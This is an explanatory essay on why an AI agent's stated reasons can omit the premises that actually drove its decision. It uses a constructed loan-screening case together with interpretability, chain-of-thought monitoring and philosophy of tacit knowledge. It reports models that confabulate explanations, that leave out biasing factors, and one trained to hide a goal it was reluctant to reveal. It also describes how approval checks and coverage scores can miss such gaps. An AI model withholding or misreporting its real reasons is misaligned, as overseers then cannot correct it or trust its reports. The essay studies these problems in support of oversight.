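# Unstated and tacit premises that an AI agent cannot articulate to its overseer

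## How a premise can be missing from an agent's explanation

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to other software, that works through a task in several steps. It reads documents, runs searches or calculations, chooses its next step, and ends with an action or a recommendation. When the outcome matters, a person or an institution often has to approve that action or recommendation first. This overseer relies heavily on the reasons the agent gives, but the agent can leave out a premise, meaning a claim that the conclusion rests on, whether or not anyone has stated it. Sometimes the agent could have stated the premise and did not. In other cases, its trained network holds the premise in a form the agent cannot put into words, so the premise will be missing even if the agent reports everything it can.

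### What an approval covers

Approval steps are commonly recommended for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build mechanisms that require an agent to pause and ask for human input, and that the organisations using the agent set these checks according to how risky and reversible each action is. The checks tend to become less effective in use. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve one request after another and stop looking closely. They also describe experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

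Suppose, though, that the overseer is rested and careful. She reads the stated reasons, finds them sound and approves the recommendation. She has judged only those reasons and whatever facts she checked. If something else produced the recommendation, nobody has judged that factor, even though she approved the result. It will probably affect the next case too, because the agent is the same.

An agent's request for help depends on a trigger within the agent, so it may not ask when one of its premises is weak. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) sets out a theoretical design for a cautious agent that passes a choice to a mentor when a comparison within its own calculations comes out a certain way. If the agent does not recognise a premise as a claim that could be false, that premise adds no doubt of its own to such a calculation. The agent may still ask out of general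 caution, but its request will not indicate which claim the overseer should check.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) provides some evidence on whether models notice flaws, by testing them on user requests that contained an unannounced one. A model that carries out such a request may have seen the flaw and kept quiet, or may have missed it. To separate these possibilities, the researchers had each model write its reasoning and its answer in different fields and scored both. The open-source models of the time still struggled to identify the flaws in the reasoning field, where they had no need to be agreeable. A model's own assumption is presumably harder to notice than a flaw in a request, because the assumption need not appear anywhere in what the model reads.

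### Weights, activations and chain of thought

A language model is a network of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next. *Activations* are the temporary values that the network computes while it processes one input. The network uses them to produce a token (a word or part of a word), adds the token to the text so far and runs again. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer.

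A premise can sit in the written text, in the activations of one run or in the weights. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which researchers found a premise in the activations that was missing from the text. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer Anthropic, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The researchers found a pattern of activations that stood for Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they suppressed that pattern and switched on the one for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". So the model did use Texas as a step, but that step existed only during the run. After the run, only the disposition to go from Dallas to Texas remains, in the weights.

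The tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. In the Dallas case, they also found a shortcut that ran alongside the two-step route.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a task requires a long enough series of dependent steps, a model has to write some of its reasoning down. Within one run of a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can feed a late result back into an early layer only by writing it down, so the text serves as its working memory. The paper also cautions that other relevant reasoning may never appear in the text. Its argument gives little assurance about short tasks. Comparing a ratio with a limit,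 or marking an application down because of one phrase in it, takes few steps, and the model need not write them down.

Even the steps an agent writes down are results, without the operations that produced them. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard while their memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval the person may read the board, think, and add one word. Someone who reads the board afterwards will find intermediate results but none of the thinking. The paper also uses the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that builds the sequence term by term needs the earlier terms to reach 42, but those terms do not show what calculation it performed on them, and another program could reach 42 while writing only some of them. A chain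 of thought can likewise be necessary for an answer without showing the rule the model used to get from one line to the next.

If such a rule is stored only in the weights, it resembles what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which guides a person's actions even though they cannot fully state it.

### A constructed loan case

Suppose a bank has an agent screen loan applications, and a loan officer approves or overturns each recommendation. For applicant A, the agent writes, "debt is 41% of income, so reject". Applicant B has the same debt ratio and repayment record, but the agent recommends approval, saying that a good record outweighs the debt. The relevant difference is one sentence in A's file, which says that A's work is seasonal. If someone deletes that sentence and runs the agent again, it recommends approval for A as well.

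In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found real pairs of this sort. In one pair, the applications differed only in a single sentence about religion. The model called the same debt-to-income ratio prohibitive in one application and tolerable in the other, and neither explanation cited that sentence.

An officer who reads only A's file has no reason to be suspicious. The ratio really is 41%, and a bank may well refuse at that level. She assumes a rule that 41% is too much, and only B's file would show her that the agent does not follow it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports similar chains of thought, which contain no incorrect causes but omit important parts of the decision.

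It would hardly have helped if the agent had written "A, a seasonal worker, has debt of 41% of income, so reject", because the text still gives the ratio as the reason. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise count a feature as verbalised when the model cites it as a justification, but not when the model merely repeats it from the input. They also count a denial. An agent that writes "the seasonal work was not a factor" has at least told the officer which feature to check.

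### The factor and the standing premise

The sentence about seasonal work is a *factor*, a feature of the input that alters the agent's answer when it is changed. Something must also make that sentence count against A, rather than for A or not at all. This is the *standing premise*, a lasting disposition in the weights. The factor is part of A's file, but the standing premise was in place before A applied and will also affect how the agent judges the next seasonal worker.

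An overseer can discover the factor and still not know the standing premise. The agent may in effect have learned that seasonal income dries up in winter, or that seasonal workers overstate their earnings, or its training data may just have happened to pair the word "seasonal" with refusals. In each case, the agent would reject A because of the same sentence. The loan officer might accept the premise about winter income but would surely reject a chance pairing in the data.

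American credit rules make the same distinction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on notices to applicants, requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. It does not require the lender to describe "how or why" a factor hurt the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence", for example, without saying that the applicant had lived there too briefly. Under that wording, if the seasonal work was a principal reason, a notice to A would have to name it along with the debt ratio, but could leave the standing premise unstated. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to correct, but an overseer needs the premise to decide whether the factor should count at all.

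### Omitted, withheld, inaccessible, inexpressible

A report is *faithful* if its statements match the process that produced the answer, and *complete* if it includes everything that mattered. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often call an explanation unfaithful when it is only incomplete. No explanation in ordinary language could list everything that a large network computed, so some incompleteness is normal. The overseer needs to know why a particular premise is missing, and there are at least four possible reasons.

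The premise may be *omitted*, meaning that it is available to the agent but the agent leaves it out. In the loan case, the agent wrote a one-line memo and gave the ratio because such memos usually contain ratios. If the officer asks whether the type of work mattered, the agent answers that it marked A down for seasonal income. Zaman and Srivastava looked for this kind of gap by having models explain the same answer many times. Some hints that had swayed a model appeared in at least one explanation, but others hardly ever did, however many samples they drew.

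The premise may be *withheld*. Suppose the developers had penalised the agent during training whenever it cited an applicant's occupation. The agent might then be able to report the point about seasonal work but withhold it, even when questioned. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions a version of Claude that researchers deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, although the researchers could find traces of it in its activations.

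A premise is *inaccessible* when the agent cannot report it. The sentence about seasonal work lowers A's chances, but no information about that influence reaches the part of the process that writes explanations. When the officer asks, the agent cites the debt ratio again, at greater length. This is confabulation, a plausible but false report that is not intended to deceive. Anthropic also describes a real parallel in arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one internal path that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1, the standard textbook method. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain sums from human writing but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such a guide.

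Finally, a premise may be *inexpressible*, meaning that no words the overseer understands can convey it. Suppose the sentence about seasonal work decides the outcome only in combination with A's pay dates, the gaps between A's addresses and some turns of phrase in the application, and that this combination matches no category bankers use. The agent might be able to detect the pattern in itself and still have no better description than "irregular finances", which the officer would take to mean something else. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have differing concepts, and propose coining new words to bridge the gap. If they are right that such words can be taught, whether a premise is inexpressible depends on the overseer's vocabulary and may change as the overseer learns new words.

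The categories can overlap, because a premise could easily be both inaccessible and inexpressible. They still help define the problem of tacit premises, which is mainly about inaccessible and inexpressible ones. Better questions can bring out an omitted premise, and changing what the agent gains by staying silent might bring out a withheld one. But even a candid and thorough agent would fail to state a premise that is inaccessible or inexpressible.

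### Why the overseer cannot tell which it is

In all four versions of the case, the officer reads the same line about 41% of income. She can ask a follow-up question, but the reply is more text from the same source. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) sorts such replies into disclosures, fabricated explanations and evasive ones, such as "my selection reflects multiple factors". The researchers could sort them because they had planted a thought in the model's reasoning and so knew what a true reply would contain. The loan officer doesn't know this. An agent that withholds its premise and one that has no access to it could both give her a fabricated reply. Either could also give an evasive reply, which might be the best that an agent with an inexpressible premise can do.

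An agent asked afterwards for its reasons may also construct them only when asked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. A model must secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers, say, 7. If the game is repeated with all randomness switched off until that last reply, the model's state before the question is the same every time, yet its final answers can differ. The number in any particular game was therefore not fixed before the user asked. Likewise, the agent's reason for rejecting A may not have been fixed before the officer asked for it. The rejection is already in the text the model processes, so the model can build a rationale around it.

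A suspicious silence does not prove that the agent withheld anything, either. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, with no motive at all. To show that a model prefers a falsehood because it misleads, he compares falsehoods that bring the model an advantage with falsehoods that bring none. The officer cannot make that comparison from one memo about one applicant. It would not help the officer much if the agent contradicted itself by calling seasonal work irrelevant on Monday and a risk on Tuesday. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model only produces text, it is not obvious which of two conflicting statements should represent its true belief.

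Checking an explanation for completeness can miss a premise in a similar way. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a chain of thought for "coverage", which is high when the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to produce the same output. An explanation that cites the 41% ratio could score well, because a human could easily get from that ratio to a rejection, even though the agent reached the rejection by different reasoning.

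The officer can also test the agent's behaviour. If she removes the sentence about seasonal work and runs the file again, the recommendation changes, which exposes the factor whatever the agent says about it. Arcuschin and colleagues note that such a gap undermines oversight whether or not the concealment is deliberate, and that is true for the decision on A. But the difference matters for repairing the agent, and the test cannot reveal it, because an omitted premise and an inaccessible one produce the same result. An officer who thinks the agent is holding something back may press it for candour and get only a more fluent confabulation.

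## Enthymemes: the premise an argument needs and the premise the reasoner used

The loan agent's memo, "debt is 41% of income, so reject", is an *enthymeme*, an argument that leaves at least one premise unstated. The memo omits the premise that 41% is too much. People often argue this way, and philosophers since Aristotle have discussed how to work out which premise would complete such an argument. But the reasoner may have used a different premise, which can easily happen when the reasoner is an AI agent.

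### From Aristotle to modern argumentation theory

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle treated the enthymeme as the public speaker's counterpart of the syllogism, an argument whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises. To show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown as its prize, he wrote, it is enough to say that Doreius has won at the Olympics. Everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown, so the hearer will supply that premise. Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, points out that Aristotle thought such omissions common in enthymemes but did not define the enthymeme by them. Stoic logicians did define it that way, and European textbooks followed them. Modern definitions usually do not limit enthymemes to syllogisms. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which *Enthymemes* (2006) quotes, applies the word to any argument that is invalid as it stands, meaning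 that its premises could be true and its conclusion false, but that becomes valid once someone adds premises thought too obvious to state.

Complete arguments are rare. Hitchcock sampled arguments from scholarly books and from calls to radio talk shows. The conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the callers' arguments.

This causes little trouble between people who share a background. Helgesson (2002), in *What is Implicit?*, repeats an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which someone asks where to buy petrol, is told there is a garage around the corner, and assumes that it is open and has petrol to sell. Helgesson adds that the background may belong to a particular group. Academic economists sometimes make claims that they all understand to be about model economies, while an ordinary citizen fills the gap with the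 wrong assumption and takes the claims to be about real economies.

The loan officer may be in the same position as the citizen. The agent learned to write memos from human text, so its memo reads like a banker's, and she fills in the rule a banker would have had in mind.

### Ennis's distinction

The philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished two meanings of "unstated assumption" in "Identifying Implicit Assumptions" (*Synthese*, 1982). A *needed* assumption is one that the conclusion requires for support, "to make the argument a good one". A *used* assumption is an unstated reason that the person actually relied on, consciously or not. Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, quotes both definitions and explains that they call for different kinds of evidence. Someone looking for a needed premise can study the argument alone, whereas someone naming a used premise is offering a hypothesis about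 the arguer. Ennis would choose the assumption that best explains what the arguer said, given everything else known about the arguer and the situation.

Any of these additions would make the loan agent's argument valid:

- If A's debt is 41% of income, the bank should reject A.
- The bank should reject every applicant whose debt is above 40% of income.
- Applicants whose debt is above 40% of income are likely to default, and the bank should reject anyone who is likely to default.
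- A's work is seasonal, and the bank should reject seasonal workers whose debt is above 40% of income.
- A's file contains the word "seasonal", and the bank should reject every applicant whose file contains it.

The list could go on, since Burke notes that infinitely many additions would repair any invalid inference. The agent's behaviour rules out some of them as the premise it used. It approved applicant B at the same 41%, which conflicts with the general rule about debt and with the claim about default. It also approved A once the sentence about seasonal work was removed, which conflicts even with the bare conditional at the top of the list. The two additions that mention seasonal work fit every run so far, but so would many others, and the officer would be unlikely to think of them from reading the memo.

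Theorists have proposed criteria for choosing among the candidates, but these are meant to find the premise the argument needs, and they can select a different premise from the one the reasoner used. Ennis would choose the most plausible candidate. Burke objects that a claim cannot be less plausible than a claim that entails it, at least once we notice the entailment. Every other candidate entails the bare conditional, so Ennis's criterion would always select the conditional, which only repeats that the conclusion follows.

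Hitchcock once proposed choosing the most general premise that is plausible in the context. His example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol. If we generalise without limit, the arguer also has to hold that people may drive without a licence, because driving is no more dangerous than cycling. Hitchcock therefore restricts the premise to recreational drugs. This is fairer to the argument, but it is still a judgement about what would be fair, and the arguer may have had a different premise in mind.

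Another criterion, which Burke calls preservation and regards as uncontroversial, excludes any added premise that would make the stated premises unnecessary. This is sensible if we want the strongest argument someone could build on them. But suppose the agent rejects anyone whose file contains the word "seasonal". Then the debt ratio really was unnecessary to its decision, and preservation excludes the one premise on the list that the agent used.

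Burke advises adding an unstated premise only if we accept it ourselves, and otherwise criticising the inference directly. An officer who follows this advice will write down a lending rule that she believes. She will have tested the argument fairly, but the agent may never have used her rule.

Philosophers also disagree about whether any unstated assumption is strictly necessary to an argument. Stephen Norris and Ennis told teachers not to ask students for such assumptions, because they believed there are none. *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) defends the opposite view, which the LSAT, the American law school admission test, relies on. Both sides are discussing what an argument requires, so neither answer would tell us which assumptions the arguer used.

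Asking the arguer may not reveal which premise they used. *What is an Assumption?* (Delin, Chittleborough and Delin, 1994) describes an informal experiment with a puzzle in which people must join nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pen. Most people begin by assuming that the lines have to stay inside the square. After one minute, the experimenter told one group of 15 students that a false assumption was blocking them, and told a second group of 15 nothing. On average, the two groups took almost the same time. In a later experiment with seven other problems, warning people in advance did not help either. These were small studies of puzzle-solving, but they suggest that a willing reasoner may get little from being told to look for hidden assumptions.

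Delin and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which someone states an assumption but does not use it. A manager says he assumes that the new engineer is as likely to be a woman as a man, then discusses the job as if only a man could fill it. He may have sincerely meant to reason from that assumption and failed out of long habit. An agent could likewise announce a lending rule and fail to apply it.

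### Carroll's regress and Toulmin's warrants

The list of additions to the loan memo mixes facts about A with rules for getting from facts to a decision. Lewis Carroll's dialogue of 1895 gives a reason to keep them apart. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise dictate two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
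- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows from them. It challenges Achilles to use logic to make it accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant the missing premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, and Achilles writes it in his notebook.

Achilles now expects the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that he is relying on another link, D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Once Achilles has written D down, the Tortoise grants it too. Achilles says that logic will now compel it to accept Z, and the Tortoise asks him to write that down as well, as E. When the narrator returns some months later, they are still going, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps.

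Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody published a response to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, although philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. Carroll states no moral. On a common reading, the Tortoise goes wrong by treating a rule of inference as one more premise. Adding C to the list gives the Tortoise another sentence to accept, but getting from the longer list to Z still takes an inference. A reasoner therefore also needs a readiness to draw the conclusion, which no further sentence can supply. Hitchcock cites several philosophers who made a similar distinction. Gilbert Ryle, for instance, took "if today is Monday, tomorrow is Tuesday" to be the principle by which we draw the conclusion of the argument "today is Monday, so tomorrow is Tuesday", not one of its premises.

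People can still state such a principle. Achilles writes C down without difficulty, and a loan officer could read "reject above 40%" and dispute it. But writing a rule down does not make anyone follow it. If the agent's memo included the 40% rule, a disposition in its network's weights would still have to produce the rejection from the rule and the ratio. An agent with a different disposition could write the same rule and reject A because of the seasonal work.

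In 1958, Stephen Toulmin called the facts that an arguer offers *data*, and whatever licenses the step from data to claim a *warrant*. In the memo, the debt ratio is the datum, the rejection is the claim, and the unstated warrant would be some lending rule. Toulmin pointed out that most warrants are substantive, meaning that they depend on how things are in the world, so a lending rule can be wrong in a way that the Tortoise's C, a truth of logic, cannot. A warrant is still a premise in the broad sense of a claim that the conclusion depends on. The sentence about seasonal work is a datum that the agent left out, and the standing premise that makes it count against A is more like a warrant.

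Hitchcock goes further and argues that, in general, no premise is missing from such arguments. When we reason to ourselves, we are not aware of leaving anything out, and we have no audience to be brief for. To judge whether a conclusion follows, he would put a variable in place of the term that the premise and conclusion share. The memo then becomes "if x's debt is 41% of income, reject x". He would then ask whether that generalisation is acceptable, both for actual applicants and for others who might have applied.

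He may be right that logicians have looked for premises where there are only warrants, but this does not solve the officer's problem. His test is whether the generalisation is good. The bank might be happy to adopt it even though the agent broke it when it approved B.

### Having a language model fill the gap

*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) automates the search for the premises an argument needs. Given a stated premise and a claim, a language model, DeepSeek v3.2, writes one to three short statements that lead from the premise to the claim. For comparison, it also writes an unhelpful chain that ends in something neutral or contrary to the claim. Other software then checks whether the claim follows.

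To check whether a claim follows from its premises, the program first uses a parser to turn each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, leaving out tense and whether nouns are singular or plural. A translator then turns the graph into a logical formula. Two sentences can express nearly the same thing in different words, so the program compares short phrases by their similarity in meaning. For example, "tiger walk" and "tiger move" score about 0.85, above a threshold of 0.6, so the program treats them as the same statement. Another model checks for phrases that conflict, such as a tiger walking and a tiger sleeping. Finally, a solver tests whether the premises contradict the denial of the claim, which would mean that the claim follows from them.

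Feng and Hunter used two existing datasets. ARCT contains everyday arguments, each with a correct and an incorrect candidate for the missing premise. ANLI contains pairs of events from a story, with two possible explanations of what happened between them. For each setting, the table gives the share of 250 items for which the program found that the claim followed. The claim should follow when the premise is helpful.

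| Premise added | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated step | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

More steps helped, but even with nothing added (top row), the program found that the claim followed in about half of the ANLI items, although these stories have a gap by design. Its loose matching evidently accepts some bad inferences. A longer chain also gives it more phrases to match against the claim, which may account for part of the gain.

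A second test mixed helpful and unhelpful chains in equal numbers. Feng and Hunter scored it by F1, which combines how many of the right cases a program finds with how often its finds are right. For recognising that a claim follows, the best scores with three steps were 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT. A program that answered "it follows" every time would also score 0.67. The program did somewhat better at recognising chains that fail to support the claim, scoring 0.75 on ANLI and 0.72 on ARCT. Feng and Hunter say the work measures how the number of steps matters within their own pipeline, and they did not test it on premises generated without restriction.

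Even a perfect version would find only the premises the argument needs. The prompt has DeepSeek connect the stated premise to the claim. For the loan memo, it would probably write something like "High debt raises the risk of default. Banks should refuse likely defaulters." A good solver might well accept that. But the procedure doesn't examine the agent that wrote the memo, so the result would be the same whether the agent relied on the debt ratio, the seasonal work or a coin toss. The officer would learn no more by asking the agent to fill the gap if it worked from its memo in the same way.

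### Is a sound argument enough?

One could reply that the officer does not need to know any of this, because her job is to decide whether A should get the loan. If the argument for rejection is sound, meaning valid with true premises, then its conclusion is true however the agent arrived at it. Similarly, a mathematical proof that someone found by luck is still a proof. Burke, too, treats assessing an argument as a legitimate aim, separate from finding out what the arguer intended.

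The reply is correct when the overseer can check the whole argument. If an agent reports that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 times 97, anyone can do the multiplication, and how the agent found the factors doesn't matter. The loan decision could be like this if the bank had a strict policy of refusing everyone whose debt is above 40% of income. The officer would verify the ratio, look up the policy and reject A. The agent's view of seasonal work would not affect whether that decision was correct.

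Most decisions that people would want an agent's help with are less clear-cut. A bank might reasonably lend or refuse at 41%, so the ratio supports the rejection without settling it, and another fact could change the decision. A's good repayment record should have changed it, because the same kind of record outweighed the same debt for B, but the memo omits A's record. To check the argument in full, the officer would have to weigh everything in the file herself, which is the work the bank gave to the agent.

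The reply also fails when the agent will decide new cases. If the officer takes the general rule about debt to be the agent's premise, she will wrongly expect it to reject B. To predict how it will decide the next seasonal worker's case, she needs the premise it used, or at least enough tests of its behaviour to make up for not knowing that premise.

She might instead check each argument as it comes and ignore what the agent will do next. Suppose the bank allows either decision at 41% as long as the memo gives an acceptable reason. For each seasonal worker, the agent writes that the debt is too high. For everyone else with the same debt and a good record, it writes that the record outweighs the debt. Every memo passes, but together the decisions amount to a policy of refusing seasonal workers, which nobody at the bank has adopted.

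## Tacit knowledge, and whether it consists of premises at all

An officer who looks for the premise the loan agent used assumes that the agent relied on a claim somebody could write down. Michael Polanyi gave reasons to doubt that the reasoner can always write down such a claim. Gilbert Ryle went further and argued that intelligent action need not rest on claims at all. If Ryle's view fits the agent, the premise the officer asks for may not exist, though she will probably still get an answer.

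### Polanyi's faces, hammers and shocks

Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought philosophers of science had paid too much attention to what laboratories publish and too little to the skills people need to work in one. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot say how. A witness can build a likeness from a police kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, but she can choose the right nose only by comparing it with the face she remembers. The kit lets her convey the face without explaining how she recognises it.

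Polanyi's explanation was that we attend *from* some things *to* another. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* with his example of a hammer. Someone driving in a nail attends to the nail, which Polanyi called focal awareness, and relies on the feeling in the palm without attending to it, which he called subsidiary awareness. A pianist who turns her attention to her fingers falters. Unlike a forgotten name, the subsidiary clues can be attended to at will, but the pianist cannot rely on her fingers as she did before while she is attending to them.

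Polanyi also drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people a large number of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they could not say which ones they were when asked. In Polanyi's terms, they attended from the syllable to the shock.

The experimenters had the list. "A shock follows this syllable" is a true and ordinary claim, but the person whose body responded to it could not state it. This is the closest of Polanyi's examples to the loan case. An officer who deletes the sentence about seasonal work and reruns the file is in the experimenters' position, and can name a factor that the agent leaves out.

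A skill is harder to turn into claims. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi wrote that skilled performers follow rules "not known as such to the person following them". A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the path must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and Polanyi observed that learning it would not teach anyone to ride. He thought such a rule could guide only someone who could fit it into practical knowledge they already had.

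Polanyi called such rules "unspecifiable". *Tacit Knowledge*, a London School of Economics guide, separates a weak reading of this word, on which the rules work without anyone specifying them, from a strong one, on which nobody could ever specify them. It argues that the weak reading fits better with the rest of Polanyi's writing. He held, for instance, that expert judgement by eye or ear survives in science only where nobody has managed to replace it with a measurement. But the guide also suggests he may have wanted both readings, the strong one to impress people and the weak one to fall back on. The choice matters to an overseer because, if the weak reading applies to an agent, someone with the right instruments might be able to state the agent's premise even though the agent cannot.

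### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge according to what keeps it unstated.

*Relational* tacit knowledge could in principle be stated, but goes unstated because of how people relate to one another. Someone keeps a secret or does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear, or nobody has yet noticed which detail matters. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of the TEA laser, an early type of high-voltage gas laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally stand its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame, just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short and its inductance low, which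 the laser needed. A builder could follow the habit without understanding inductance, which became the common explanation only later. Collins and Thorne add that although any one piece of relational knowledge can become explicit, new research keeps bringing in more.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge goes unstated because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Collins's main example is balancing on a bicycle. Scientists can state how it works, and engineers can build machines that do it, but a rider cannot use the equations fast enough to stay upright. This kind, too, can be stated in principle, but the statement would be of little use to someone who has the skill.

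*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Riding a bicycle in traffic, for example, requires a sense of what other road users expect, which differs from place to place and changes over time. Collins considers the collective kind the strongest, because nobody knows how to make it explicit.

An agent's hidden premise does not fit neatly into this scheme, which Collins designed for people. A premise that the agent leaves out only because nobody asked resembles relational knowledge. A premise spread through the weights is closer to somatic knowledge. It is already written down in one sense, since engineers can copy and print the weights, but no loan officer could read them as a reason for rejecting A.

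### What an expert community knows

Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack collective tacit knowledge. Their main evidence comes from Collins's research among gravitational-wave physicists. He sent a small group of them a paper by a university physics professor that attacked the standard detector design. Although one respondent praised its text, equations and figures, the physicists recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further. They said they had never heard of the journal or the author, that the author had achieved little in science, and that the journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of names. They also mentioned its style and its resemblance to other cranky attacks on relativity. Collins added his own reason, that their training had already directed their attention elsewhere.

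According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn to make such judgements through years of talk within small, closed groups. Language models miss this talk because they learn mainly from written text, and little may have been written about an idea when it is new. A model might still agree with the physicists, because fringe claims are rare in its training text. But a model that dismissed claims for being rare would also dismiss every radical new idea. The physicists, by contrast, knew that they might be overlooking an unknown Einstein and took that risk deliberately.

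Collins and Thorne call these judgements almost entirely tacit, yet the physicists put most of the list into words when asked. They presumably left unstated how much each item should count. Collins and Thorne note that someone could construct an index of self-citation but would find it hard to know where to set the limit. In the terms of the loan case, the physicists named their factors but not the standing premises that gave those factors their weight.

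The paper also includes a test based on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch, which doubles the chance of winning the car. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 language models a version in which the players were survivors of an apocalypse, and every model recommended switching. In all ten human answers they analysed, the respondents considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. The puzzle doesn't say which prize the contestant wants. The models answered as if it were the car, a premise that most of the people saw was open to question.

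The test is weak evidence about what models can learn. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and set four aside, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. The models are also well over a year old. Collins and Thorne predict that later models will handle the puzzle because people will have written about it by then. A later success would therefore fit equally well with their theory and with the rival view that models have become better at reasoning. Telling the two apart would require a steady supply of new puzzles.

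Still, the argument gives one reason why the officer may be wrong to assume the agent used the rule a banker would have had in mind. Experienced lenders probably share standards that no manual contains, and the agent may never have learned them. Collins and Thorne accept that models that handle speech could eventually acquire some of this knowledge, but they think it would take exposure as structured as a human apprenticeship.

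### Ryle's objection

The discussion so far treats tacit knowledge as something a person or machine has but cannot put into words. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something, and denied that knowing how reduces to knowing that. A witty person knows how to make good jokes but cannot state the rules for making them, and Ryle saw no reason to suppose that she consults such rules privately.

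Ryle supported this with a regress much like the one in Carroll's Tortoise dialogue. If acting intelligently always meant first considering a proposition about how to act, people could never begin. Considering a proposition is itself something they do well or badly, since they can pick an irrelevant one or apply it stupidly. To do it well, they would first have to consider another proposition, and so on. He concluded that know-how is an ability, which people show in what they do.

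On this view, the phrase "tacit premise" is misleading because it suggests that the loan agent holds an unspoken sentence, when it has only a disposition to reject certain applicants. A disposition cannot be a premise, because it cannot be true or false. Martin Davies's stricter notion of tacit knowledge, which *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies to language models, requires an implicitly represented rule that causally affects behaviour.

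Ryle's objection is a problem for anyone who expects to find a list of sentences inside the agent. It matters less for the officer's purpose, because she can ask what would have to be true for the agent's disposition to be a good one. Rejecting A is justified only if seasonal workers default more often than other people with the same debt and the same repayment record. She can check that claim against the bank's own loans. The justification needs this premise, but the agent may not have used it. And if the agent responds to a thousand faint cues at once, as we seem to do with faces, the claim may be too complex for the officer to check.

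In 1968, the philosopher Jerry Fodor granted that an organism can know how to do something without being able to explain how it is done, but he insisted that there must be an explanation. He argued that this explanation would consist of rules that can be stated, because if a machine can match what the organism does, the machine's program gives the rules, and we can translate a program into English. The London School of Economics guide objects that similar behaviour can have different causes. For example, a mechanical watch and a quartz watch both tell the time, but taking one apart teaches us little about how the other works.

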